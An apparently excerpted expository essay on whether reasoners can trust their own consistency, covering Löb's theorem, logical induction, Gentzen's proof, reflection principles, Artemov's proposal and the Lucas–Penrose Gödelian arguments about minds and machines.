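- If her probability is above one half, she is certain of that too. She is then certain that the sentence is false, so her probability is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so her probability is exactly one half. The reflection principle makes her certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around one half. But it does not make her certain that the probability is exactly one half, so she can remain unsure whether the sentence is true. A KD45 agent cannot avoid contradiction this way, because its beliefs are all-or-nothing.

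The principle gives Anna accurate beliefs about her own probabilities but does not make her confident that her theory is consistent. The existence proof works for any consistent theory, including N, so a reasoner who starts from N can satisfy the principle and still be certain that both PA and N are inconsistent. Also, no machine could compute these probabilities for a theory with enough arithmetic, because they give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0.

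### Confidence in longer and longer searches

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language and improves them day by day while a slow process proves theorems. The paper treats the probability of a sentence A as the price of a share that pays a dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices cannot be exploited, which means roughly that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

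The probabilities become coherent only in the limit. After seventeen days, an inductor might give "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B alone a probability of 0.01, because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works in these sentences.

Suppose a logical inductor works from PA, and PA is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let Cₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for Cₙ on day n approaches 1 as n increases.

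The trading picture explains why. Each Cₙ is a theorem of PA, because all the texts of that length can be checked within PA, although this may take far longer than the age of the universe. Suppose a trader buys a share in Cₙ whenever its price on day n is below 95 cents, and waits for a proof of each one before buying the next. Every share is eventually worth a dollar, so if the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make unlimited profits. The price of Cₙ on day n must therefore stay at or above 95 cents from some day on, and the same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

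This differs from proving that PA is consistent. Con(PA) covers proofs of every length in a single sentence, whereas each Cₙ covers only proofs up to a fixed length. Gödel's second theorem never prevented PA from proving each Cₙ. The inductor becomes confident of them long before anyone could carry out the checks, by extrapolating from experience. For an inductor working from PA, the probabilities compare as follows:

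| Sentence | Does PA prove it? | Probability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cₙ: no proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols | Yes, for each n | Approaches 1 |
| PA is consistent | No | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| PA is inconsistent | No | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| PA plus the axiom "0 = 1" is inconsistent | Yes | Approaches 1 |

Even in the limit, the inductor does not rule out that PA is inconsistent. This is compatible with near-certainty about every Cₙ because the theorems supplied to the inductor never exclude non-standard models like those of N. This somewhat resembles the preface paradox, in which someone is highly confident in each claim but less confident in all of them together. Here, though, the inductor's doubt about each particular Cₙ disappears in the limit.

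*Logical Induction* concedes that one could easily achieve high confidence in each Cₙ alone by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction, much as the process for equations assumed that each had no solution. But anyone following that policy would also trust inconsistent theories until the contradiction was found. If there is an efficient way to write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, one for each day, an inductor learns to give the nth theory's consistency a probability close to 0 by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is extremely long.

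A later paper on prediction markets, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), clarifies what the price of a sentence like Con(PA) means. If shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, the market would be predicting provability, and shares in Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) would both be worthless, since PA proves neither. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings in every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. One share in each sentence is then worth a dollar in total, so in the limit the two probabilities add up to 1, although no proof in PA will ever settle how to divide the dollar between them.

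We can also make the inductor certain of Con(PA) by conditioning its probabilities on that sentence. The result is a logical inductor for PA plus Con(PA), and it is uncertain whether this larger system is consistent.

### Trust in future beliefs

Because confidence in PA is different from confidence in one's own reasoning, Garrabrant and colleagues also tested their inductor on sentences about itself. For sentences of the form "On day n, the probability of this sentence is below 80%", the inductor's probabilities approach 80% as n grows. If the price were noticeably lower, traders would buy because the sentence would be true, and if it were noticeably higher, they would sell because the sentence would be false. The price eventually gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

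The inductor also comes to treat its future probabilities as reliable. Roughly, its probability for A, given that it will later assign A a probability above 95%, is at least 95%, even if its current probability for A is low. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, describes this as inductors having "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

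This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for formal systems, but it is approximate and allows exceptions. One exception is the sentence "My probability for this sentence next week will be below one half". The inductor gives this sentence a probability near zero if it assumes that next week's probability will be exactly one half, but about one half if it assumes only that next week's probability will be extremely close to one half. So it can trust its later probabilities in general and still expect to improve on them for a paradoxical sentence.

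The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. On any given day, an inductor could still assign a very high probability to PA being inconsistent.

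## Grounds for trusting one's own reasoning without a proof

Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and a logical inductor that works from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Most mathematicians believe that it is anyway. They need not worry about the missing proof because, as Smullyan argued, an inconsistent arithmetic would prove its own consistency, since it would prove every sentence. If PA leaves any sentence unproved, then it is consistent. But this is no argument for PA's consistency, because Gödel's proof that PA cannot prove its own consistency assumes that PA is consistent.

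Frege's system of 1893 helps distinguish proof, belief, knowledge and entitlement. Because the system was inconsistent, it proved every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency. Frege believed that the system was consistent until he heard from Russell, but he did not know it, because it was false.

Frege may still have been *entitled* to rely on his axioms, in the philosophers' sense of having a right to rely on something without an argument for it. On Crispin Wright's 2004 account, people are entitled to a presupposition of their inquiry if they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Frege seems to have met these conditions until Russell's letter arrived, although he later admitted that the faulty axiom had never seemed as obvious to him as the others.

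If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, the sentence stating this has no proof in PA. People believe it anyway, and Gödel's theorems don't prevent them from knowing it. Whether they know it depends on their grounds for believing it.

### Gentzen's proof from outside

One possible ground is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof, which relies on the fact that certain processes must end. Suppose someone writes down a pair of whole numbers and keeps replacing it with a smaller pair. A pair is smaller if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second number is smaller. The pair (2, 1,000,000) may therefore follow (3, 5). The process can take very long, but it must end, because the first number can drop only finitely often, and the second can drop only finitely often between those drops.

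Gentzen used a much longer ordering of this kind. Its elements are the *ordinals* below one called ε₀. We can write each of them as a finite expression with whole numbers, sums, products and powers of a symbol ω, such as ω^ω + ω² + 3, and a machine can tell which of two expressions is smaller. The pair (3, 5) corresponds to ω × 3 + 5. In the simpler version that Gentzen published in 1938, the argument runs roughly as follows:

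1. Assign one of these ordinals to every proof in PA, by a mechanical rule.
2. A mechanical procedure turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would therefore produce ordinals that decrease for ever. No sequence of ordinals does that, so PA has no such proof.

The first two steps need only a very weak part of arithmetic. The third needs the principle that no mechanical procedure produces an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀. For any particular ordinal below ε₀, PA can prove that every such sequence starting there ends. It cannot prove this for all of them at once, since it could then carry out Gentzen's argument and prove Con(PA).

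Unlike a proof in ZFC, Gentzen's proof avoids PA's induction axioms for complicated statements, in which "for every number" and "there is a number" alternate many times. It therefore gives a reason to trust PA to someone who doubts those axioms but finds it clear that the decreasing sequences must end. It doesn't help someone who doubts induction altogether, because the third step is itself a form of induction, along a much longer ordering than the whole numbers. People who never doubted PA also gain little from it. Alfred Tarski, for example, said that the proof had made the consistency of arithmetic more evident to him by no more than an epsilon.

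### Accepting a system and accepting its consistency

Most people who trust PA have never studied Gentzen's proof. They think PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and that true axioms do not lead to contradictions. This short argument already takes them beyond PA, to a system that adds Con(PA) as an axiom.

Con(PA) is the simplest *reflection principle*, a statement or set of statements expressing trust in a system. A stronger one, *local reflection*, consists of all sentences of the form "if PA proves A, then A". When A is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to Con(PA).

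Even Con(PA) justifies more trust in PA than it seems to, as Freund (2019) pointed out in *Provability of Consistency*. Suppose PA proves that an equation has no solution. If the equation had one, PA could also prove that by calculation, and would be inconsistent. So anyone who believes that PA is consistent can trust every proof in PA that an equation has no solution. Consistency does not justify the same trust in proofs that an equation does have a solution. The system N is consistent but proves ¬Con(PA), which amounts to a false claim that a particular equation has a solution.

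Someone who has accepted PA + Con(PA) can add the statement that this system is consistent, then do the same for each new system. The union of this infinite series of systems, called PA^ω, proves the consistency of every system in the series but, if consistent, not its own, so we can add that too and continue. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. No consistent system in them proves its own consistency, but a person who extends their beliefs this way does not need one that does, because each step adds trust only in a system they have already accepted.

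It is less clear why accepting a system should commit anyone to its consistency, since its consistency does not follow from its axioms. *Reflecting on believability* notes that philosophers often call it irrational to accept a system but not its consistency, and treats justifying this step as a fundamental problem. *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) argues that justified belief in the axioms carries over to a reflection principle. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) makes the weaker claim that reflecting on a system one accepts can give warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. This kind of warrant is close to Wright's notion of entitlement.

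Walter Dean objected in 2015 that someone's reason for accepting a system may not be a reason to accept its reflection principles. For example, someone who accepts only reasoning about particular finite calculations could accept each proof in a weak system of arithmetic without having any view about all of its proofs at once.

The commitment therefore seems to depend on why a person accepts the axioms. If they think the axioms are true, they can hardly deny that the system is consistent. If they use the axioms because nothing has gone wrong so far, their evidence of consistency is only as strong as that record. Reflection also cannot make up for bad axioms. Frege could have used the same short argument in 1893 to conclude that his system was consistent, although it was not.

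### Systems that prove their own consistency

Some consistent systems do prove a sentence that states their own consistency in some sense, at the cost of something the second theorem assumes.

The crudest method, from Grobner (2026), *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, defines "provable*" as "provable and different from the sentence 0 = 1". PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. But this notion violates condition D2, since A and "if A, then 0 = 1" could both be provable* while 0 = 1 is not.

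Rosser's notion of provability, which ignores a proof if a proof of the negation has a smaller code, is less crude but has a similar weakness. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out in 2019 that even Robinson arithmetic proves the "Rosser consistency" of many inconsistent theories. This happens whenever the theory's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms instead, in a paper of 1960. List the axioms of PA in order, and count an axiom only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it taken together. PA can prove that the axioms that count are consistent:

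- If no contradiction ever appears along the list, all the axioms count. A contradiction would have to come from finitely many of them, so there is none.
- If a contradiction does appear at some point, no axiom from that point on counts, and the earlier ones are consistent.

If PA is consistent, Feferman's description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. Provability defined using this description satisfies D1 and D2, so by the second incompleteness theorem it must violate D3.

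A person could do the same with their opinions by listing them and calling only those before the first contradiction their "beliefs". They would then be certain that their beliefs were consistent, but they might not know which of their opinions were beliefs. Whittle (2017) objects in *Proving Unprovability* that a similar method, which builds consistency into the definition of a proof, would make even Frege's system consistent. We want to know whether a system would be consistent without the safeguard, and PA can't prove that about itself.

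Dan Willard's systems in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* weaken arithmetic itself. They can prove facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, but not that every pair of numbers has a product. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers very quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, but squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. The reasoning behind the second theorem requires very large code numbers, and Willard's systems cannot prove that all of them exist. Some of the systems also restrict the rules of proof.

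Each system has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. Adding the assumption that multiplication is always possible makes two of Willard's constructions fail, but one of them still works with an idealized version of the floating-point multiplication that computers use.

A reasoner who followed one of Willard's systems could consistently affirm that the system is consistent, but would have to stay undecided about whether every two numbers have a product. The affirmation would be no evidence of consistency, because its proof only quotes an axiom. Willard bases his own belief that the systems are consistent on a separate proof made outside them.

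### Artemov's series of statements

Artemov keeps both PA and the usual notion of proof, but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express PA's consistency. He takes the consistency of PA to be the series of statements "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. Since PA has no single sentence equivalent to the series, he has to define what it means to prove a series.

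*Provability of Consistency* (2026) uses *selector proofs*. A selector proof consists of a program that, given a number n, writes out a proof in PA of the nth statement in a series, and a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds. Mathematicians often reason like this. For instance, they accept that PA proves "X if and only if not not X" for every sentence X because they can see how to write out the proof for any X.

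For consistency, the program must show that a given text is not a proof of 0 = 1. If the text is not a valid proof, this is easy to check. If it is valid, the program finds the complexity of its most complex line. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each level of complexity it can define truth for the sentences up to that level. The program uses the definition for the level it found to show that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not one of the lines.

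More complicated texts need stronger definitions of truth, and no finite part of PA's axioms is enough for all texts. Artemov concludes that the second theorem rules out only *compact* proofs of consistency, which use a fixed finite part of the axioms.

One objection is that selector proofs are too easy to find. Grobner describes a program that works for any system with enough arithmetic, consistent or not. Given n, the program checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the program writes out the check as a proof that n codes no such proof. If it does, the program extends the proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of the same statement, since everything follows from a contradiction. So even PA with the extra axiom "0 = 1" has a selector proof of its own consistency.

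Heck made a similar point in 2019 about a related notion. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that this notion was not his proposal. In his 2026 paper, Artemov rejects programs like Grobner's as contrived and requires a selector proof to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He adds that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on informal judgement when they exclude Rosser's version.

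That seems fair, but it means that all the persuasion comes from the informal proof, and only someone who already accepts PA's axioms at every level of complexity will accept that proof. The program's success also doesn't by itself establish that PA is consistent. For any particular n, we can run the program and read the proof. To conclude that no number at all codes a proof of 0 = 1, we have to trust that whatever PA proves in this way is true, which is a reflection principle that PA lacks.

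Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, was not persuaded that the proposal offered any new philosophical insight, because logicians had long known that systems can prove consistency piece by piece. The two sides agree on which sentences PA proves but disagree about whether the series or the single sentence should be called "consistency".

### "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself"

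A 2008 essay by Yudkowsky compares Peano arithmetic (PA) with two stronger systems. PA+1 adds local reflection for PA, which means an axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ. Self-PA adds the same axioms for Self-PA itself. This definition looks circular, but the method used to prove the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate.

If every theorem of PA is true, then every axiom of PA+1 is also true, so PA+1 is consistent. Self-PA is inconsistent because, for every sentence A, it proves "if Self-PA proves A, then A", and so by Löb's theorem it proves A.

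A system can be sound without proving that it is sound. If PA is sound, every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true, but PA proves only some of them. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* notes that Löb's theorem does not rule out a system that proves only truths. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* presents a puzzle that depends on confusing truth with provability. If the truth of "if A is provable, then A" were enough to establish A, every unprovable sentence would be true, including 2 = 1. Löb's theorem avoids this result because it requires a proof of the conditional, not just its truth.

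Yudkowsky then says, by analogy, that people should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because they think it. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. "I believe it, so it is true" is a bad argument simply because it would support a false belief just as well as a true one.

The theorem applies to people only if they trust every one of their possible beliefs and meet the other conditions of the proof. Someone who thinks "I am usually right about directions" has not accepted anything like the axioms of Self-PA. KD45 agents trust all their beliefs, but they remain consistent because their language has no self-referential sentences.

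The advice also leaves open why anyone should trust the rules, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He notes that people rely on past experience when they conclude that relying on past experience works, and that he had been unable to show that this is inconsistent. He leaves open whether Löb's theorem applies directly to such cases, so his conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests.

The *Cartoon Guide* mentions that the theorem may also be a problem for self-modifying AI systems, which would need to trust the reasoning of systems like themselves. According to *Löb's theorem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, this problem became much less important to researchers after the invention of logical induction.

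The *Cartoon Guide* also states that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent", which readers have disputed. One commenter objected to the word "soundness" because a formal system has no access to truth beyond how its rules handle sentences. In March 2023, a reader asked in *Why do the Sequences say that "Löb's Theorem shows ..."* where the claim came from, since Löb's theorem doesn't directly state it.

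In the discussion that followed, the reader accepted that a system cannot prove its own consistency, but thought it was a much stronger claim to say that asserting its own soundness would make a system inconsistent. Another participant replied that this follows from Löb's theorem. A system that asserts its own soundness asserts that every sentence is true if provable, even sentences it refutes, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and by the theorem it then proves those sentences too.

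This reply is correct if "asserting its own soundness" means proving "if A is provable, then A" for every sentence A. But the word "becoming" is misleading, because a formal system does not change. Adding such axioms to PA defines a different system, Self-PA, which is inconsistent from the start.

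## Gödelian arguments about minds and machines

A consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet many people feel sure that they are consistent. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) took this as a real difference and argued that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both had to assume that the mind is consistent and knows that it is, but Smullyan's reasoner could not believe in its own consistency without becoming inconsistent.

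### Lucas's argument

By a machine, Lucas means a device with a definite number of types of operation. It may choose at random, but only between permitted steps. With enough time and paper, one could write its operations down as a formal system whose theorems are the sentences that the machine can produce as true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of my mind, and let F be its formal system.
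2. I can do arithmetic, so F contains arithmetic.
3. F is consistent.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
5. I can see that G is true.
6. I can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so it is not a complete model of my mind.

Step 3 requires the mind to be consistent, because F is a model of the mind. Step 5 requires the mind to know that F is consistent, because Gödel's reasoning establishes G only if F is consistent. Lucas acknowledges that we must "be able to say that it is consistent".

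Lucas compares the debate to a game. The mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, moves first by naming a particular machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that this is a victory over only one machine, since another machine could produce that sentence. Lucas replies that defeating the machine named is enough, because the mechanist has to find a single machine that matches the mind. If the mechanist adds the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own.

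Lucas concludes that "the mind always has the last word". But Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that a machine's consistency is not enough for Lucas to repeat his argument each time a mechanist adds the Gödel sentence. For example, the system N, which is PA plus ¬Con(PA), is consistent but refutes its own Gödel sentence, so adding that sentence would make the machine inconsistent. It would then produce every sentence, so Lucas could not find one it fails to produce. The additions can continue without causing inconsistency if the original system is 1-consistent, but then Lucas also has to know that it is.

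### Seeing that the Gödel sentence is true

Hilary Putnam had objected to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. He argued that we can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F proves this conditional too, as the proof of the second theorem shows, so the machine can prove as much about G as we can.

Lucas replies that the second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency inside the system. A mind, he argues, can step outside the system and give informal reasons for thinking itself consistent. He adds that a machine cannot reach this conclusion but "a mind which is not a machine" can. A mechanist need not accept that, since it presupposes what Lucas is trying to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether we can step outside ourselves in the way we can step outside Peano arithmetic.

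Even good informal reasons for believing "I am consistent" would support "F is consistent" only if I knew that F was a model of my mind. If I merely suppose that it is, I can conclude only "if I am F, then G is true", and the machine may be able to produce that conditional too.

Against Lucas, Artemov argues that machines can verify their own consistency. He holds that Con(F) is stronger than F's real consistency, which F can verify by a selector proof. Even if he is right about what "consistency" means, this does not refute Lucas, who needs only one sentence that he can see to be true and the machine cannot prove. Con(F) would still be such a sentence.

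A result of Stanisław Krajewski's, which Cheng restates, does more damage. Suppose Lucas had a mechanical method that answered every consistent machine with a sentence which that machine does not produce. His answers, taken together, would then be inconsistent:

1. Because the method is mechanical, some machine lists exactly Lucas's answers.
2. If the answers were consistent, this machine would be consistent, so Lucas would answer it with a sentence that it does not list.
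3. But it lists all his answers, so this is impossible.

A machine can write down the Gödel sentence of any given system. But the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent system is false, so Lucas also has to recognize which systems are consistent. No mechanical method can do this. He would need a non-mechanical way, and whether minds have such a power is the question at issue.

Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967, that we may be machines without knowing which machines we are. A program for all of human arithmetic might be too complicated for anyone to understand, and so nobody could see that its Gödel sentence was true. Lucas answered in 1996 that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. But he also needs a reason to think that the program is consistent, which is harder to get, and a computer that prints the sentence does not give him one.

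C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have a similar limitation. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. A reasoner, whether a person or a machine, may be unable to consistently assert a sentence about itself that others can assert, so the example does not prove that other people have a mental ability Lucas lacks.

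### Inconsistent minds

Putnam also suggested to Lucas, in conversation, that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence along with everything else, so step 4 fails. Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but says that their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that if we were inconsistent systems, we would happily affirm both halves of a contradiction and be prepared to say anything.

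That inference depends on classical logic. Omar contradicted himself about Friday without believing that the moon is square, so the fact that people do not say just anything is weak evidence that their beliefs are consistent.

Lucas considers machines that contain a contradiction but never display it. One such machine would reject the longer of two proofs whenever it had proved both p and not-p. Another would put its axioms in order and drop the last one involved in the contradiction. These rules resemble Rosser's notion of proof and Feferman's way of counting axioms. Lucas objects that such a machine would apply a rule of inference on one occasion and not on another, only to avoid trouble, which he calls special pleading. His objection is fair for mathematical proof, but the author in the preface paradox also declines to combine a thousand beliefs into one, arguably with good reason.

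Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that provisionally accepts unproved sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that if the machine follows definite rules, one can construct a Gödel sentence for it in the usual way. This does not follow, because the sentences the machine eventually settles on may form a set that no machine can list, and the consistency of that set does not by itself make it incomplete.

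In *This Gödel is killing me*, first published in 1976, Hutton (2003) argues that nobody is entitled to assert their own consistency. Given n propositions and their negations, a mind can accept at least one of these 2n sentences in 2²ⁿ − 1 ways. Only 3ⁿ − 1 of the resulting sets are free of direct contradictions, because a consistent mind can accept each proposition, accept its negation, or accept neither. With two propositions, 8 of the 15 sets are consistent. If every set were equally likely, the chance of being inconsistent would pass 0.99 at 17 propositions.

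Hutton admits that the sets are not equally likely, so these figures are weak evidence about real people. In his main argument, he takes knowing that one is consistent to mean giving this a probability of 1. By Bayes's theorem, no evidence can lower a probability of 1. But a rational person should take evidence of their own inconsistency seriously, so Hutton concludes that he does not know whether he is consistent.

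*This Gödel is killing me* (Lucas, 2003) is a 1976 rejoinder to Hutton's paper of the same title and year. Lucas objects that people do not accept beliefs independently of each other, since what they already believe guides them. He also denies that knowledge requires certainty, because someone who has looked up the next train in the timetable knows when it leaves without having ruled out a derailment. He compares belief in one's own consistency to the belief that the future will resemble the past, arguing that we cannot prove either belief but have to presuppose both to think at all.

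Lucas seems right about knowledge, and Hutton's argument fails if knowing something does not require a probability of 1. But fallible knowledge creates a problem for Lucas's own argument. Suppose the machine has to match everything he asserts on adequate grounds. Some of these assertions may be wrong, as Frege's were, so we can no longer assume that F is consistent. If the machine has to match only what he can prove, F may be consistent, but Lucas describes his confidence in his own consistency as an act of faith. If he does not prove that he is consistent, the machine does not have to prove it either.

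### Penrose's two arguments

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tries to do without the weakest steps in Lucas's argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates two arguments in the book. One of them relies on inspecting the system:

1. Suppose that a sound formal system F captures everything that mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians would not rely on dubious principles, so they could see that F's axioms are true and its rules valid.
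3. They could therefore see that F is sound, and so consistent.
4. They could then see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
5. F does not prove this sentence, so F does not capture everything they can establish.

Step 1 assumes that mathematicians are accurate, and step 3 assumes that they can know F is accurate. Chalmers grants that mathematicians are accurate but rejects step 2, because F might come from a simulation of an entire brain. Some set of axioms and rules yields the same sentences as the simulation, but the rules could be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

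Penrose (1996) replies that he meant to show only that such a system is far-fetched. He asks how natural selection could have produced an algorithm that handles mathematics beyond standard set theory, when such mathematics was of no use to our ancestors. This is a reasonable question about evolution, but Gödel's theorems do not help answer it.

Penrose puts more weight on an argument that requires no inspection. Let "I am F" be short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof available to me":

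1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". The axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now established that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. I did so by my own methods, so F also proves this conditional.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 3.
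6. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

Step 2 requires my methods to be sound. Step 4 also requires that I can establish their soundness by those same methods, because otherwise the reasoning could not be carried out in F. Chalmers presents a version of the argument that assumes "I know that I am F", and that version would show only that I cannot know which system I am. Penrose insists that merely supposing "I am F" is enough. Chalmers finds no obvious flaw like the one that spoils Lucas's argument, and looks for a deeper one.

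### The same trouble without machines

Chalmers credits Daryl McCullough, a computer scientist, with the main idea of his objection to Penrose. If a thinker can do arithmetic, has beliefs that satisfy the three derivability conditions, and firmly asserts his own consistency, a contradiction follows. The argument is the one used for Smullyan's type 4 reasoner, with the diagonal lemma in place of the native. It does not assume that a machine could list the thinker's beliefs. Chalmers therefore concludes that Penrose blames the wrong assumption, and that we should give up "I know that I am sound" rather than "I am F".

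*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) illustrates the point with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose is unassailably convinced that all his unassailable beliefs are true, he will come to believe this sentence and thereby make it false, as Smullyan's visitor did with the native's remark.

In a thought experiment by McCullough, a subject answers questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button. The experimenter asks, "Will you press the 'no' button?" Neither button gives a truthful answer, but the subject can privately know that the answer is no. McCullough then replaces the buttons with a probe that reads the subject's beliefs and flashes a "yes" or a "no" light, and the question becomes "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes that it won't, it flashes. If the subject believes that it will, the "yes" light flashes instead.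 An accurate subject therefore can't have a belief either way, so neither light flashes and the answer is no. Subjects who assume their own accuracy can work this out, but believing the conclusion makes them wrong. Thinking harder would not help them, nor would having a brain that no computer could simulate.

McCullough also gives the example of adding every true sentence of arithmetic to the axioms of ZFC. No machine can list the theorems of the resulting system, but set theory can define them, which is enough to construct a Gödel sentence. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. McCullough therefore argues that if Penrose's reasoning worked, it would rule out every mathematical description of the mind, including descriptions that no computer could follow. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which applies Gödel's ideas to AI, states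 that it does not aim to separate AI systems from human reasoning.

Penrose replies that self-trust is harmless if it covers only a restricted class of sentences. He considers sentences stating that a particular computation never stops, which include every sentence of the form "this equation has no solution". A system might assert such a sentence exactly when it is true, and also reflect, without asserting this, that all its assertions are true. This system would not be mechanical, and the sentence "this system never asserts me" would not belong to the restricted class. The system would therefore never have to assert or deny that sentence, so no contradiction would arise.

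The reply shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. But a mechanical system could also trust itself in this private way. It would contradict itself only if it recognized its own program and used its self-trust to assert that this program never produces "0 = 1", a statement that does belong to the restricted class. McCullough had already concluded that if our reasoning is mechanical, then either it is unsound or we cannot know both what it is and that it is sound.

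### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". He equated the first half with the claim that no finite rule could yield all the evident axioms of mathematics. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions of equations, and one is absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind could devise, in any system, would settle it. Gödel added that both halves could be true.

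The mind in question is an idealized one. Cheng, who follows the philosopher Peter Koellner here, considers what a human mind could know in principle, leaving aside the defects and limits of actual people. The argument for the disjunction is short:

1. Suppose that a machine could list every arithmetical sentence that the idealized mind can know.
2. Whatever the mind knows is true, so the list is consistent.
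3. By Gödel's first theorem, some true sentence is missing from the list. Its negation is false, so that is missing too.
4. The idealized mind can therefore never settle this sentence, which amounts to a problem about an equation.

Gödel's argument requires the mind's mathematical knowledge to be consistent, but it does not require anyone to examine the program and know that it is consistent. Lucas needed that knowledge because he wanted to assert the Gödel sentence himself, whereas Gödel concludes only that some unsettled problem exists.

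The disjunction would be of little interest without the idealization. D. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could print it. Lucas answered that the question is what a person could do, not what they actually do before they die. But Savelyev warns that the idealization can itself add an ability that no machine has. For example, the self-correcting process for equations settles more than any machine can decide, but only if it runs for ever. An idealized mind might therefore surpass every machine even if every actual brain is mechanical.

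Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. According to *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024), he agreed with Kant that reason would be "fatally irrational" if it could ask questions it could not answer, and so he denied that any problem is absolutely unsolvable. But he knew that his theorems ruled out neither such problems nor mechanism. His belief that the mind surpasses machines rested on this optimism about reason.

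### Adding knowledge to arithmetic

To find out how much really follows from the theorems, logicians developed *epistemic arithmetic*. It adds to Peano arithmetic an operator K, for what the idealized mind knows, and these axioms:

- The mind knows every logical truth.
- If it knows p and "if p, then q", it knows q.
- Whatever it knows is true. Logicians call this *factivity*.
- If it knows p, it knows that it knows p.
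- It knows the axioms of arithmetic and all the axioms above.

By the last of these, the mind knows that whatever it knows is true. It therefore knows that it does not know "0 = 1", which means it knows its own consistency. This does not lead to the Knower paradox, because K is an operator and the diagonal lemma applies only to predicates.

The system becomes inconsistent if the mind also knows which program it is. William Reinhardt proved this in the 1980s, and Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. To be program e is to know exactly the sentences that program e lists. "Program e lists the sentence with code x" is a predicate of ordinary arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to it and supplies a sentence D:

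1. D ↔ program e does not list D (arithmetic)
2. KD ↔ program e lists D (I am program e)
3. KD ↔ ¬D (lines 1 and 2)
4. KD → D (factivity)
5. D (lines 3 and 4, since if D were false I would know it, and it would then be true)
6. KD (I know lines 1, 2 and 4, and D follows from them)
7. ¬D (lines 3 and 6)

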